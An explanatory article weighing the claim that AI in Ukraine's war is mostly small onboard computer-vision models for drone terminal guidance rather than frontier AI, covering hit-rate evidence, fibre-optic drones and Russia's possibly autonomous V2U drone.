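# Is AI in Ukraine's War Narrow Onboard Vision Rather Than Frontier AI?

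## The "AI war" story and the correction to it

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) on the front line in Ukraine consists of small computer-vision models that help a drone recognise a target and fly the last stretch to it, rather than large language models or other general-purpose AI. People usually say this to correct the story that the war, which Russia widened into a full-scale invasion in February 2022, is the first "AI war". No single analyst has defended the correction in quite these words. It combines findings from journalists, drone engineers and researchers at two Washington institutes, and these sources do not all mean the same thing by it.

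The dispute is mostly about the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera. Radio interference, or jamming, often cuts the pilot's connection before the drone reaches its target. Terminal guidance is one remedy. The pilot picks a target while the video is still coming through, and software then steers the drone into it.

A narrow model is an AI model trained for one task or a few related ones, such as spotting vehicles in video. Most computer-vision software, which finds, classifies or follows objects in images, is narrow. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and its developers train it, and usually run it, in large data centres. A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, learns from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise and plan in words. Many language models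 are too small or too old to count as frontier models. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and adapt it. Onboard processing, or edge processing, means running a model on a small computer inside the drone instead of on a distant server. In principle, any kind of model could run there if it were small enough to fit.

### The case for an AI war

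GZERO Media's *Ukraine’s AI battlefield* (2024) repeated a description of Ukraine as a "living lab for AI warfare", and Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI* called the conflict "possibly the first truly AI war". Gizmodo's reason was that both armies had come to rely on small drones to scout, identify targets and drop bombs. That is a good reason to call it a drone war, but a pilot with a radio link and a screen can do all three without AI.

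A stronger case rests on how many parts of the war involve AI. In November 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Bondar sorted the military uses of AI in Ukraine into six areas: autonomy in drones and other machines, open-source intelligence and work against disinformation, situational awareness and command, mine clearance, training simulations, and damage assessment. Five of the six have little to do with steering a drone into a target. Bondar's next report for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, says that AI replaces 99 percent of human labour in extracting intelligence from text and sound.

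Ukraine's government makes the same argument by pointing to how widely AI is used. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes AI being used throughout the "kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it. Software compares the ground below with stored maps to navigate without satellites, neural networks pick out equipment and soldiers, the drone locks on and flies in, and AI then helps to assess the damage. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, has said that AI is "in use virtually everywhere" but has also warned that it can make mistakes, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

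The most ambitious version comes from Danylo Tsvok, head of the AI centre that the defence ministry founded in March 2026. Tsvok told Reuters that "AI will form a new paradigm of warfare" and is "already actively doing so" (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). Tsvok expects AI systems to merge into a single network that oversees the battlefield and recommends decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. If the war lasts, Tsvok expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years. Tsvok told AP (2026) that AI was a matter of Ukraine's survival, and in LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026) called it an asymmetric answer to an enemy with more soldiers. Russia appears to be moving in the same direction. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters of concern about Moscow's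 growing use of AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could greatly shorten the planning of each strike.

This supports "AI war" more as a forecast than as a description of the present, since Tsvok's network is still in the future and Hunder notes in the same article that pilots still fly most drones. Some of the enthusiasm also comes from people with a commercial interest. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) opens with the view of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that the war has brought one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history. Schmidt's company supplies AI-equipped drones to Ukraine. The argument from breadth still holds, because Ukraine's war is an "AI war" if that means one in which AI helps with a great many military tasks. UNITED24 Media's *AI arms race* goes further and claims that AI is "no longer just a support tool" but central to operations.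 The correction disputes only this stronger claim.

### The correction in its holders' words

Bondar, who wrote the six-part list above, has also done the most to establish the correction. The two are consistent, because in the 2024 report Bondar found AI in many places but judged its use "experimental" and mostly supportive. In the March 2025 report, Bondar described Ukrainian companies building "small AI models on small datasets" rather than large, all-encompassing ones. They do this because small models run fast on weak, inexpensive chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage or equipment.

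Bondar put it more bluntly in an interview with Nover for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. When contacts in the Ukrainian military read foreign coverage, they would respond, "Come on, we’re so far from real killer robots and AI wars." Bondar added that most attack drones make a single flight, so it makes no sense to fit one with a huge model and the expensive chip it would need. The soldiers object to the idea of machines that fight by themselves, and they take "AI war" to mean that, so an official who uses the phrase for software that sorts intercepted messages is not contradicting them.

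Two sources from 2026 drew a sharper contrast with frontier AI. Bondar (2026) concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia's progress "does not reflect a breakthrough in frontier AI" and that Russian developers had instead put "narrowly defined machine learning functions" into drones and battlefield software. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (October 2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose firm The Fourth Law makes terminal-guidance units for Ukrainian FPV drones, says the drones are "just sort of calculators" and calls their onboard software "very different" from the AI in the data centres that "power Claude".

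Azhnyuk has an interest in making an AI weapon sound harmless, and he made the calculator remark in reply to a question about killer robots. But he also contrasted his product with the AI that drives a Tesla, which relies on computer vision too, so part of his contrast is between a modest vision system and a very demanding one. The Kyiv Independent likewise describes terminal guidance as "fairly simple machine vision" and compares it to the focus tracking in a decent camera. It also explains that a ChatGPT-sized system isn't put on the drone because it needs a data centre, and a drone most needs to steer itself when its data link fails.

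Specialists in autonomous weapons have reached a similar view from outside Ukraine. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American policy on such weapons. He spoke to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, during a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Horowitz thought Anthropic was probably right that large language models are not fit to run autonomous weapons. For Ukraine, he described a much simpler system, a drone with an algorithm and perhaps a library of permitted targets that carries on when jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying at the time that frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Amodei's statement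 is consistent with the evidence from Ukraine but does not add to it, because it is a judgement about what armies ought to use.

Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk of AI in Ukrainian drones. "War's also a business," she told the Kyiv Independent, and a company that can advertise an AI system has an advantage over its rivals.

### "Machine learning" against "AI"

Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War makes a different correction in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Stepanenko distinguishes "machine learning" from "AI" and finds a good deal of machine learning on the battlefield but very little AI.

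In this usage, machine learning covers predictable, specific tasks that need little computing power or memory, such as navigation without GPS, image recognition, homing and locking on to a target. A drone with these abilities still needs a person to identify the target and to modify or retrain the model when conditions change. AI covers tasks that would otherwise take human intelligence, such as analysing data, identifying and selecting targets without help, changing course as events unfold and coordinating a swarm. It needs complex algorithms, a great deal of computing power, a large data cloud and long testing. Stepanenko classes drones with machine vision as not fully AI-enabled because they can memorise a target's image and follow it but cannot tell targets apart on their own.

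She concedes that the definitions overlap and that many people count machine learning as AI. The concession matters because computer scientists ordinarily treat machine learning as a branch of AI, and a neural network that recognises tanks is a standard example of both. Ukraine's defence ministry and Bondar use the terms this way too. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* names computer vision as one of the two core technologies of Russia's military AI, along with natural language processing.

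Another difficulty is that Stepanenko's boundary between machine learning and AI depends largely on how much a machine does without a person, and much less on how the software works. By this standard, a drone with a vision network that can detect and classify vehicles has machine learning if the pilot must choose among the vehicles it marks, but moves towards AI if its makers let it choose for itself, even though the network is the same and may run on the same chip. Two observers could agree on everything this drone does and still disagree about whether it has AI, so the dispute is partly about how to define the term.

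Apart from her objection to the wording, Stepanenko makes a factual claim about early June 2025. She found that neither army was using drones with these capabilities at scale, and that both were focusing on drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and need no AI. This could change with time. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has since counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use against Russian targets, but many of them do what Stepanenko calls machine learning, so the count does not refute her claim under her own definitions.

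### Three claims in one sentence

The correction consists of three independent claims: the model is narrow rather than general, it runs on the drone rather than elsewhere, and it assists while a person chooses. People state them together because all three are true of a typical FPV drone with terminal guidance.

Many AI models are neither frontier nor narrow. According to Bondar, Russian developers build government and military applications on open-weight models, including the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. These are general-purpose language models, and an army can use them without competing at the frontier. Bondar's finding that Russia has made no breakthrough in frontier AI therefore does not show that it uses only vision models.

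Narrow models don't have to run on a drone. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-management system, runs a vision model over incoming video to find Russian equipment. Transformer describes drones in Ukraine that use a small onboard vision model for split-second judgements while "everything else happens in the cloud", and points out that a frontier model could help with a killing from a data centre. "Everything else" is surely an overstatement for a drone valued for working without a link. But the underlying point is sound, because you can't tell from a drone's chips which models helped find its target an hour earlier.

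How much a weapon's software decides is also a separate matter from how advanced that software is, as older weapons show. Horowitz gives the example of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can target and fire on incoming missiles by itself once an operator switches it to automatic. Weapons of this type have been in service since the 1980s and mostly run on deterministic algorithms, which are far simpler than any modern vision network.

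Ukrainian engineers could have taken that step with the parts they had in early 2025. Bondar told Nover that a drone with one chip for target recognition and another for autonomous flight could find a target, decide to strike and attack. The armed forces did not allow it because the software still made too many false identifications. In one case it classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one, though nobody died. A person stayed in charge because the military distrusted the model, which can change as models improve or losses mount. In March 2025 Bondar wrote that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. By April 2026 she judged that Russia had likely fielded it in a drone called the V2U, but she still saw no frontier AI behind it.

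A weapon that must choose targets without a data link has to carry its model onboard, as Horowitz argues, so a system that works only through the cloud cannot run it. Most drones that carry a model still leave the choice to the pilot, so an onboard model does not show that the drone chose its own target. This makes the claim about human choice the hardest to check from outside. Investigators who open a captured drone can identify its processor and see whether it has a radio. If it has no radio, no operator could have stepped in. If it has one, whether a person had to confirm the strike may depend on a software setting or an order to the crew, and the wreckage may show neither.

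## How a small vision model guides a drone, and how well it works

A module from Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, is a good example of terminal guidance in practice because the company demonstrated versions of it to CSIS and NPR more than a year and a half apart.

### From lock-on to impact

The module consists of a camera and a small computer with its software, and it cost about $50 to $100 in early 2025. In the demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flew using an ordinary video feed with part of the picture enlarged. The feed was coarse analogue video, which is still common because it is cheap and reliable. When the pilot spotted a moving truck and flipped a switch, a red square appeared around the truck and the software took over the flying.

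One algorithm then followed the truck from frame to frame while another flew the drone, correcting its course as the truck moved. A separate neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline, which helps the tracker stay on the truck instead of drifting onto the road behind it.

NPR saw the same sequence in a field outside Kyiv in October 2026. A pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When the monitor flashed red to show that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew to the car by itself. The software takes control for the last 500 metres, and its neural network has learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. This was a manufacturer's demonstration, so it shows that the sequence works but not how often it works in combat.

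Russian developers describe a similar division of labour for their Tyuvik attack drone, which they said went into serial production in May 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War, operators choose the target and the drone then strikes it without further help.

After lock-on, the drone can keep flying towards its target without its pilot. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. A drone under remote control loses its link inside that radius, just when steering matters most, while a drone that has locked on from farther away keeps going. The same is true if a hill or building blocks the radio signal. If the link survives, some systems let the pilot keep helping. VGI-9, which manufacturers told CSIS is one of the most widely used systems in Ukraine, lets the pilot nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank.

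This works only if the pilot has found a target before the drone loses its link. VGI-9 partly solves this with a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area, but the pilot still needs the video back to choose a target.

Software on the drone also works from fresher pictures than the pilot does. CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the difficulties pilots face. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres from where the pilot sees it. These are presumably the bad cases, since an FPV drone would be hard to fly using pictures three seconds old. But even a half-second delay would put the vehicle about 8 metres from where it appears.

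### Tracking, recognising and navigating

A drone can follow a target without recognising what it is. In *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) explain that the most basic terminal-guidance systems track contrast in the picture, using software that needs no training. More advanced systems use machine learning to tell types of object apart, which helps them stay locked on when the surroundings are cluttered or the target is partly hidden. Some "AI drones" therefore contain even less AI than a narrow vision model.

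Target recognition software also scans the picture for possible targets, marks them and labels them by type. A Ukrainian system called ZIR has labels for infantry, tanks, artillery, trucks and civilian cars, among others. CSIS gives its lock-on range as one kilometre. A label such as "truck" does not identify whose truck it is, so the pilot has to judge that, except on the few drones that may choose their own targets.

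Long-range attack drones use computer vision for navigation too. Software works out where the drone is by comparing the camera's view with satellite images and terrain data stored on board. This lets the drone keep to its route through the belt of Russian jamming along the border, which is some 60 kilometres wide. The method has difficulty over uniform ground with too few landmarks, according to Vyacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian specialist, in *Эксперт раскрыл, в каких условиях бессильна навигация дрона с помощью ИИ* (2026), an item from Звезда, the Russian defence ministry's television channel.

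A drone that navigates by itself may still need a pilot for the last part of the flight. In early 2025 the Lyutyi, the Ukrainian drone reportedly behind up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew parts of its route autonomously, but its final approach was mainly manual. With an FPV drone that has terminal guidance, a pilot flies first and the software takes over for the last few hundred metres.

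### Why the models are small

Bondar's main reasons for small models were that they run fast on cheap chips and that engineers can retrain them quickly. At one byte per parameter, a hypothetical vision model with 10 million parameters needs about 10 megabytes of memory just to store its parameters. A hypothetical frontier model with 500 billion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, or 50,000 times as much. A single-use drone computer that costs less than $100 can hold the vision model but not the frontier model.

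Speed is another constraint. Real-time video analysis generally means processing 30 or more frames a second, according to CSIS, which leaves at most about 33 milliseconds per frame. A vehicle at 60 km/h moves roughly half a metre in that time. A larger model that took two seconds to answer would bring back the delay that onboard software is meant to remove. Running the large model in a data centre would make the drone depend on its radio link again.

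A drone could carry a small language model. By the same arithmetic, a model with one billion parameters needs about one gigabyte, which a modern phone can hold. A drone could also carry a small vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text together and can describe a scene or follow a written instruction. But the evidence on fielded drones points to simpler software. The case studies that CSIS published in March 2025 describe trackers, detection networks and navigation software, but no vision-language models. In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues found that most frontline applications were narrow functions such as terminal guidance, route correction and target tracking. Their finding allows for exceptions, such as an experimental drone with a small vision-language model.

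The Fourth Law's drone runs a deep-learning network on its small onboard computer. Kostiuk and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that computer vision suits the final approach because it avoids the expensive hardware they say deep learning needs. The hardware a drone needs depends more on the size of its vision model than on whether that model uses deep learning.

Quick retraining helps developers keep up with new camouflage and decoys and fit a model to a particular drone. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Bondar says that pictures from high-flying reconnaissance drones may be unsuitable for training a low-flying FPV drone, and that even the type of camera matters. Ukrainian developers therefore take free, publicly available models and retrain them on combat footage, often for a specific drone and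 sector of the front. Bondar says they first planned one "huge mega-platform" to do everything, but slowly realised that small datasets were enough to train useful models.

### How often the drones hit

According to Bondar's report for CSIS, autonomous navigation, a category that includes terminal guidance, raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of drones per hit falls from 5–10 to about 1.3. Bondar reports a drop from eight or nine drones per target to one or two.

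These figures come from interviews, and Bondar writes that several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. Their agreement is some evidence, but Bondar also interviewed manufacturers, who benefit from high figures, and people in a small industry may repeat a number they have all heard. The report gives no count of flights and describes no trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software.

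It is also unclear which flights the 70 to 80 percent includes. If, for example, only half of the drones get close enough for the pilot to lock on, and three-quarters of those hit, the success rate is 75 percent counted from lock-on but 37.5 percent counted from launch. The lower rate for ordinary drones probably includes those that crash or lose their link on the way, so comparing it with a rate counted from lock-on would overstate how much the software helps.

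The pilot's skill also makes a large difference. Frontline operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots typically succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without terminal guidance. Raising that rate to 70 to 80 percent would make them about 1.4 to 2.7 times as effective. An ordinary pilot who improved from 15 to 75 percent would become five times as effective. The software therefore helps inexperienced pilots most, and they can learn to use its autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. An army short of trained people may gain more from improving these pilots than from further improving its best crews.

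A hit does not always destroy the target. Drone operators use the term "reasonable impact radius" to mean that the drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point. An expert who steers the drone all the way to the target may do more damage per hit than the software, and the success rates do not measure this.

Enthusiasts have claimed much larger gains than these numbers support. If half of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance and each of those was three or four times as likely to hit, a fleet of the same size would have 2 to 2.5 times the killing power, because the other half would hit no more often than before. Breaking Defense calculated that the increase would "easily" be twelve-fold. A drone that already hits 10 percent of the time can improve at most tenfold, so better guidance alone cannot justify Azhnyuk's claim to NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times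 more effective".

### The weaknesses of 2025 and the fibre-optic rival

Two months after Bondar's report, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine-vision drones for almost two years gave a much less favourable account. In remarks collected by the Institute for the Study of War, the manufacturer said the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on the tactical drones used along the front. Terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but with quadcopters, which make up most FPV drones, crews struggled even to get within range of a target. The drones also had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

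This conflicts with a CSIS report published in March, in which the average recognition range in combat was one kilometre and VGI-9 could supposedly strike vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. Differences in cameras and targets may explain part of the gap, because a tank in open country is much easier to recognise through a good camera than a half-hidden car is through a cheap one. The makers of the better systems also had more reason to talk about them, while the complaints come from a single developer and may reflect problems with one product as much as with the technology. Neither account is based on published test results, but the developer's complaint about getting within range supports the suspicion that a hit rate counted from lock-on would leave out many of the failures.

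The head of another Ukrainian drone firm had described a similar problem in the summer of 2024. Guidance algorithms were weak, and pilots struggled to keep their link to the drone from the moment of launch because Russia had placed its jammers along the front line rather than near the targets.

Russia also had trouble with its Lancet, a larger attack drone that had gained machine vision in 2023. The drone's automatic lock-on mode had faults in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. One video cannot show how common the fault was, but Russia then appeared to abandon the feature, according to Breaking Defense.

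Meanwhile both armies turned to a simpler solution, the fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin cable behind it. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands back, so the pilot can steer all the way to the target without AI. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but wire-guided missiles have used the same principle for decades, and factories can produce the drones in large numbers. Russia began using them to serious effect in mid-2024. By the following spring Ukraine was hurrying to catch up, and a Ukrainian company commander cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that Ukrainian forces were concentrating on fibre-optic drones.

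In early 2025, then, both armies were putting more effort into fibre-optic cable than into onboard vision to counter jamming. This supports the correction's scepticism about an "AI war", but it also means that a typical attack drone of that period had no onboard vision model. By February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues credited both fibre-optic and computer-vision drones with undermining jamming, although fibre-optic control is a much simpler technology.

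### How many drones have AI guidance

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the roughly 2 million drones its factories made that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher, because the 10,000 included only drones that definitely used AI guidance. Units and volunteers also buy drones, and some of those could have come with guidance modules that no central contract recorded.

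Bondar, an analyst, estimated at the time that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, though this was not an official target. Neither army was using such drones at scale that spring, which suggests that Ukraine was still far short of that share by the middle of the year.

Total drone production has since grown sharply. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put it at 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In October the defence ministry said its procurement agency's drone orders were 5.5 times the previous year's level and deliveries almost 3.7 times (Powers 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). These figures do not separate drones with AI guidance from the rest.

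Orders for AI-guided drones have also grown. Germany is paying for 50,000 FPV drones from the Ukrainian firm SkyFall with autonomous targeting software from the American firm Auterion, as Chiu (2026) reported in *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine*. This order is five times Ukraine's whole known purchase in 2024, but it is only half of one percent of 10 million drones, the same share as the 10,000 bought in 2024. The overall share in 2026 is probably well above that, because NPR found that dozens of Ukrainian units already use The Fourth Law's autonomous drone, and other companies sell similar systems. However, these figures are not enough to calculate it. Hunder's observation that pilots still fly most drones sets only a loose upper limit, because a pilot also flies a drone with terminal guidance for most of its journey.

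There are some signs that recognition has improved. In October 2026, a speaker quoted in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив»*, an article for Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service, said that the AI spots a target from a kilometre away and puts a box around it even when the pilot may not see it. That is twice the distance at which the developer said in 2025 that FPV cameras failed. But ZIR already had a stated range of one kilometre in early 2025, so more soldiers may now have equipment that only a few had then. According to *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, AI helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but it cannot yet fully replace the operator.

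## Narrow models that may choose their own targets

A drone that carries only a small vision model doesn't necessarily have a person deciding what it attacks, though Azhnyuk's comparison of his drones to calculators may suggest otherwise. Russia's V2U drone is the main reason to doubt that a person always decides, but the evidence about what the V2U decides for itself is weaker than some accounts imply.

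An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's policy on such weapons uses nearly the same definition, which does not depend on how advanced the software is. Under this definition, a person can still choose the time, the search area and the types of object to attack before launch.

### Who picks the target

With ordinary terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target and the drone follows it. Such drones aren't autonomous weapons under this definition, though manufacturers often call them autonomous because they fly the last stretch by themselves. The standard version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made largely of foam and plywood, uses this kind of guidance. According to Bondar, its software follows contrast and movement without recognising the target.

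Other drones can propose a target and wait for a person to approve it. Recognition software such as ZIR does the proposing by drawing boxes around possible targets. The pilot's control depends on how clear the image is and how much time there is to decide. A pilot who has one second to accept or reject a blurry box has much less of a choice than one who can study a clear image for ten seconds.

A drone can also find, select and attack a target without human approval. This may need very little new software, because a detection network already gives each object it detects a label and a confidence score. A programmer could have the drone pass the highest-scoring "vehicle" straight to its tracker instead of showing it to a pilot. Human approval needs a working data link, so if jamming cuts the link before anyone has chosen a target, the drone must either abort the attack or select a target itself.

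### Russia's V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) first spotted the V2U in September 2024 at a "Tanker Day" event in Kazan, Russia. Its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*. By mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, reported 30 to 50 flights a day across several areas of the front.

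The V2U takes off from a catapult and carries a warhead of about 3 kg. Estimates of the electric version's range run from 40 to 80 km. On 9 June 2025 HUR reported that captured examples contained a high-quality camera, a downward-facing laser sensor, a 128-gigabyte drive and a small Chinese computer board. The board held a Jetson Orin, a commercial AI module from the American firm Nvidia. HUR suggested that the drone could navigate by comparing the camera's view with images stored on the drive. It also said the V2U could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence".

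Accounts differ on whether an operator can control the drone. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, published a day after HUR's findings, lists a radio relay among the parts. Calibre Defence and Long War Journal report that an operator could fly the V2U manually over an LTE mobile network, using a Ukrainian SIM card. Bondar, writing in April 2026, describes a drone with no communications link.

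Ordering the wrecks by date resolves most of this conflict. Bondar reports that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained LTE modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. The "radio relay" probably refers to the LTE router. Russia seems to have removed it by the autumn, which left Ukraine with no control signal to jam.

The most-cited attack happened before this change. On 24 May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. By his account, the drones detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, circled above them and dived. Bondar adds that the drones had departed from a planned mission, and she treats the attack as a sign that they chose their own targets and decided as a group. She also writes that Russia has continued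 to develop the V2U despite "resulting civilian casualties", but she gives no number, and neither do Long War Journal and Calibre Defence. Calibre Defence calls the attack an "attempted strike".

V2Us intercepted that summer still had modems, so a Russian operator could have seen the market through the camera and ordered the attack. The incident alone therefore doesn't show that the drones chose their targets. Attacks by the later V2Us, which no operator could have steered in flight, would be better evidence, but the published accounts don't describe any in similar detail.

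If the drones did choose their targets, Long War Journal suggests two possible explanations. The AI may be unable to tell some civilian targets from military ones, or Russia may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. According to Calibre Defence, tanks and howitzers are fairly easy to detect because little else looks like them, but a drone can't detect soldiers in a civilian car unless it sees them get in. A model could therefore label every vehicle in Velykyi Burluk correctly and still attack civilians.

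The V2U's behaviour in groups is even harder to interpret. Russia has reportedly flown the drones in groups of two to about half a dozen, some with coloured markings on their wings. If air defences shoot one down, the others reportedly take evasive action and regroup. Bondar thinks the drones may recognise one another by the markings, though she calls this an inference, and may fly at different heights to stay in view. In June 2025 Long War Journal had presumed that they could communicate by LTE or Wi-Fi. HUR did not address swarming.

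### What the wrecks can prove

A missing modem is strong evidence that nobody approved the attack during the flight. It doesn't prove that the drone chose the target, because a crew could have loaded a building's coordinates before launch, as crews do with cruise missiles. The AI module doesn't prove this either, since navigation by camera also needs a capable computer. The case for autonomous selection depends on the hardware, HUR's statement about the software, and flights in which the drones appeared to search, taken together. That case is reasonable, but a log of what the software detected and chose on a particular flight would be much better evidence, and none of these accounts includes one.

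Footage can make a drone look more or less autonomous than it is. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero said its Lancet had hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, which seemed to suggest that AI had taken over the final approach. Bondar reports that Ukrainian specialists doubted this because the flight path in the video looked more like that of a drone under direct human control.

Nearly all the physical evidence about the V2U also comes from Ukraine. The Ukrainian government has an interest in showing that Russia uses machines that hunt people, especially when those machines contain American chips that sanctions were supposed to keep out of Russia. But Ukrainian soldiers need to know whether jamming will stop a V2U, so investigators have a practical reason to identify the hardware correctly. The investigators' claims about parts, which are backed by photographs, deserve more confidence than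 their claims about the drone's targeting decisions.

### Why Bondar changed her finding

Bondar wrote in March 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. The V2U had then been in known combat use for only about a month, and HUR did not publish its findings until June. By April 2026, she could draw on Ukrainian examinations of earlier and later V2Us and reports of their flights, and she concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

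The difference between Bondar's two findings therefore reflects both new evidence and a change in the drone. She is right to call the claim "likely", but in the introduction to the same study she omits that qualification and writes of fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, which goes beyond the evidence from the wrecks.

Bondar doesn't accept every Russian claim about autonomy, though. The manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but she found no public evidence that it had fielded them, and members of the Ukrainian military could not confirm their use. Her study also drew on interviews with foreign experts on the Russian armed forces, so she isn't just repeating HUR's announcement, but her judgement is not based on an independent examination of a V2U.

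The change also didn't depend on a breakthrough in AI. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a computer-vision network that the software company Ultralytics released in 2020. Its largest standard version has only about 87 million parameters. The drone's Jetson Orin computer also has room for a small language model, so the evidence that the V2U's AI is narrow is the network it reportedly runs, not the computer's size.

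Bondar writes that the V2U recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is an odd description of YOLOv5, which assigns each object it detects to a category it learned in training. Bondar may mean that the drone does not understand the wider scene, such as why people have gathered in a market. She attributes Russia's progress to such narrow functions and calls the result "functional independence at the tactical edge", not comprehensive autonomy.

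### A Molniya without an antenna

The V2U may not be the only Russian drone of this type. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a Molniya that struck a Ukrainian facility and had no visible control antenna. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said it contained only a camera and a computer, a combination previously seen only on the V2U. He concluded that navigation, target selection and the attack "will become fully autonomous".

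This is a forecast based on one wreck. A Molniya without an antenna could be flying to a fixed target that its crew chose before launch. TechRadar notes that no independent laboratory has confirmed which chip the wreck contained, and that Ukraine's classification of the V2U as an AI-enabled weapon hasn't been independently confirmed either.

Beskrestnov also believes that Russia is using the V2U to train its neural network. That is plausible only if Russia gets the drone's footage back, as Calibre Defence pointed out about an earlier version of his claim. A one-way drone without a modem can't send it. But Ukrainian experts have described a reconnaissance V2U that carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute, so its crew could recover the footage.

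If the Molniya acquires the V2U's abilities, autonomous weapons could become much more common. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. The original Molniya reportedly cost about $300. An AI module would add to that price, but the airframe and production lines already exist.

### Ukraine's own practice

Ukraine has kept a person in charge of the decision to attack, mainly because recognition software made too many mistakes. In October 2026, the pilot still chose the target for The Fourth Law's drone.

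Some soldiers also object to autonomous targeting on principle. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports the views of two. Danylo, a drone pilot with the 108th Territorial Defense Brigade, accepts AI help with targeting only after a human has identified the threat. Vasyl, of the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade, argues that nobody should trust algorithms with human lives. These are personal opinions, but they are not based only on error rates, so a more accurate model might not satisfy either man.

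Ukraine has nevertheless tested drones that are supposed to find targets themselves. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, announced the GOGOL-M, a carrier drone that can release two FPV drones up to 300 km away. He said that AI on the smaller drones could select and strike targets such as aircraft and air-defence systems without GPS. The claim came from a minister promoting Ukrainian technology, so it is better evidence of what Ukraine wants to build than of how its army normally fights. A parked bomber deep inside Russia would also be an easier test than a car near the front, because it is distinctive and the software could not mistake nearby Ukrainian soldiers for Russians.

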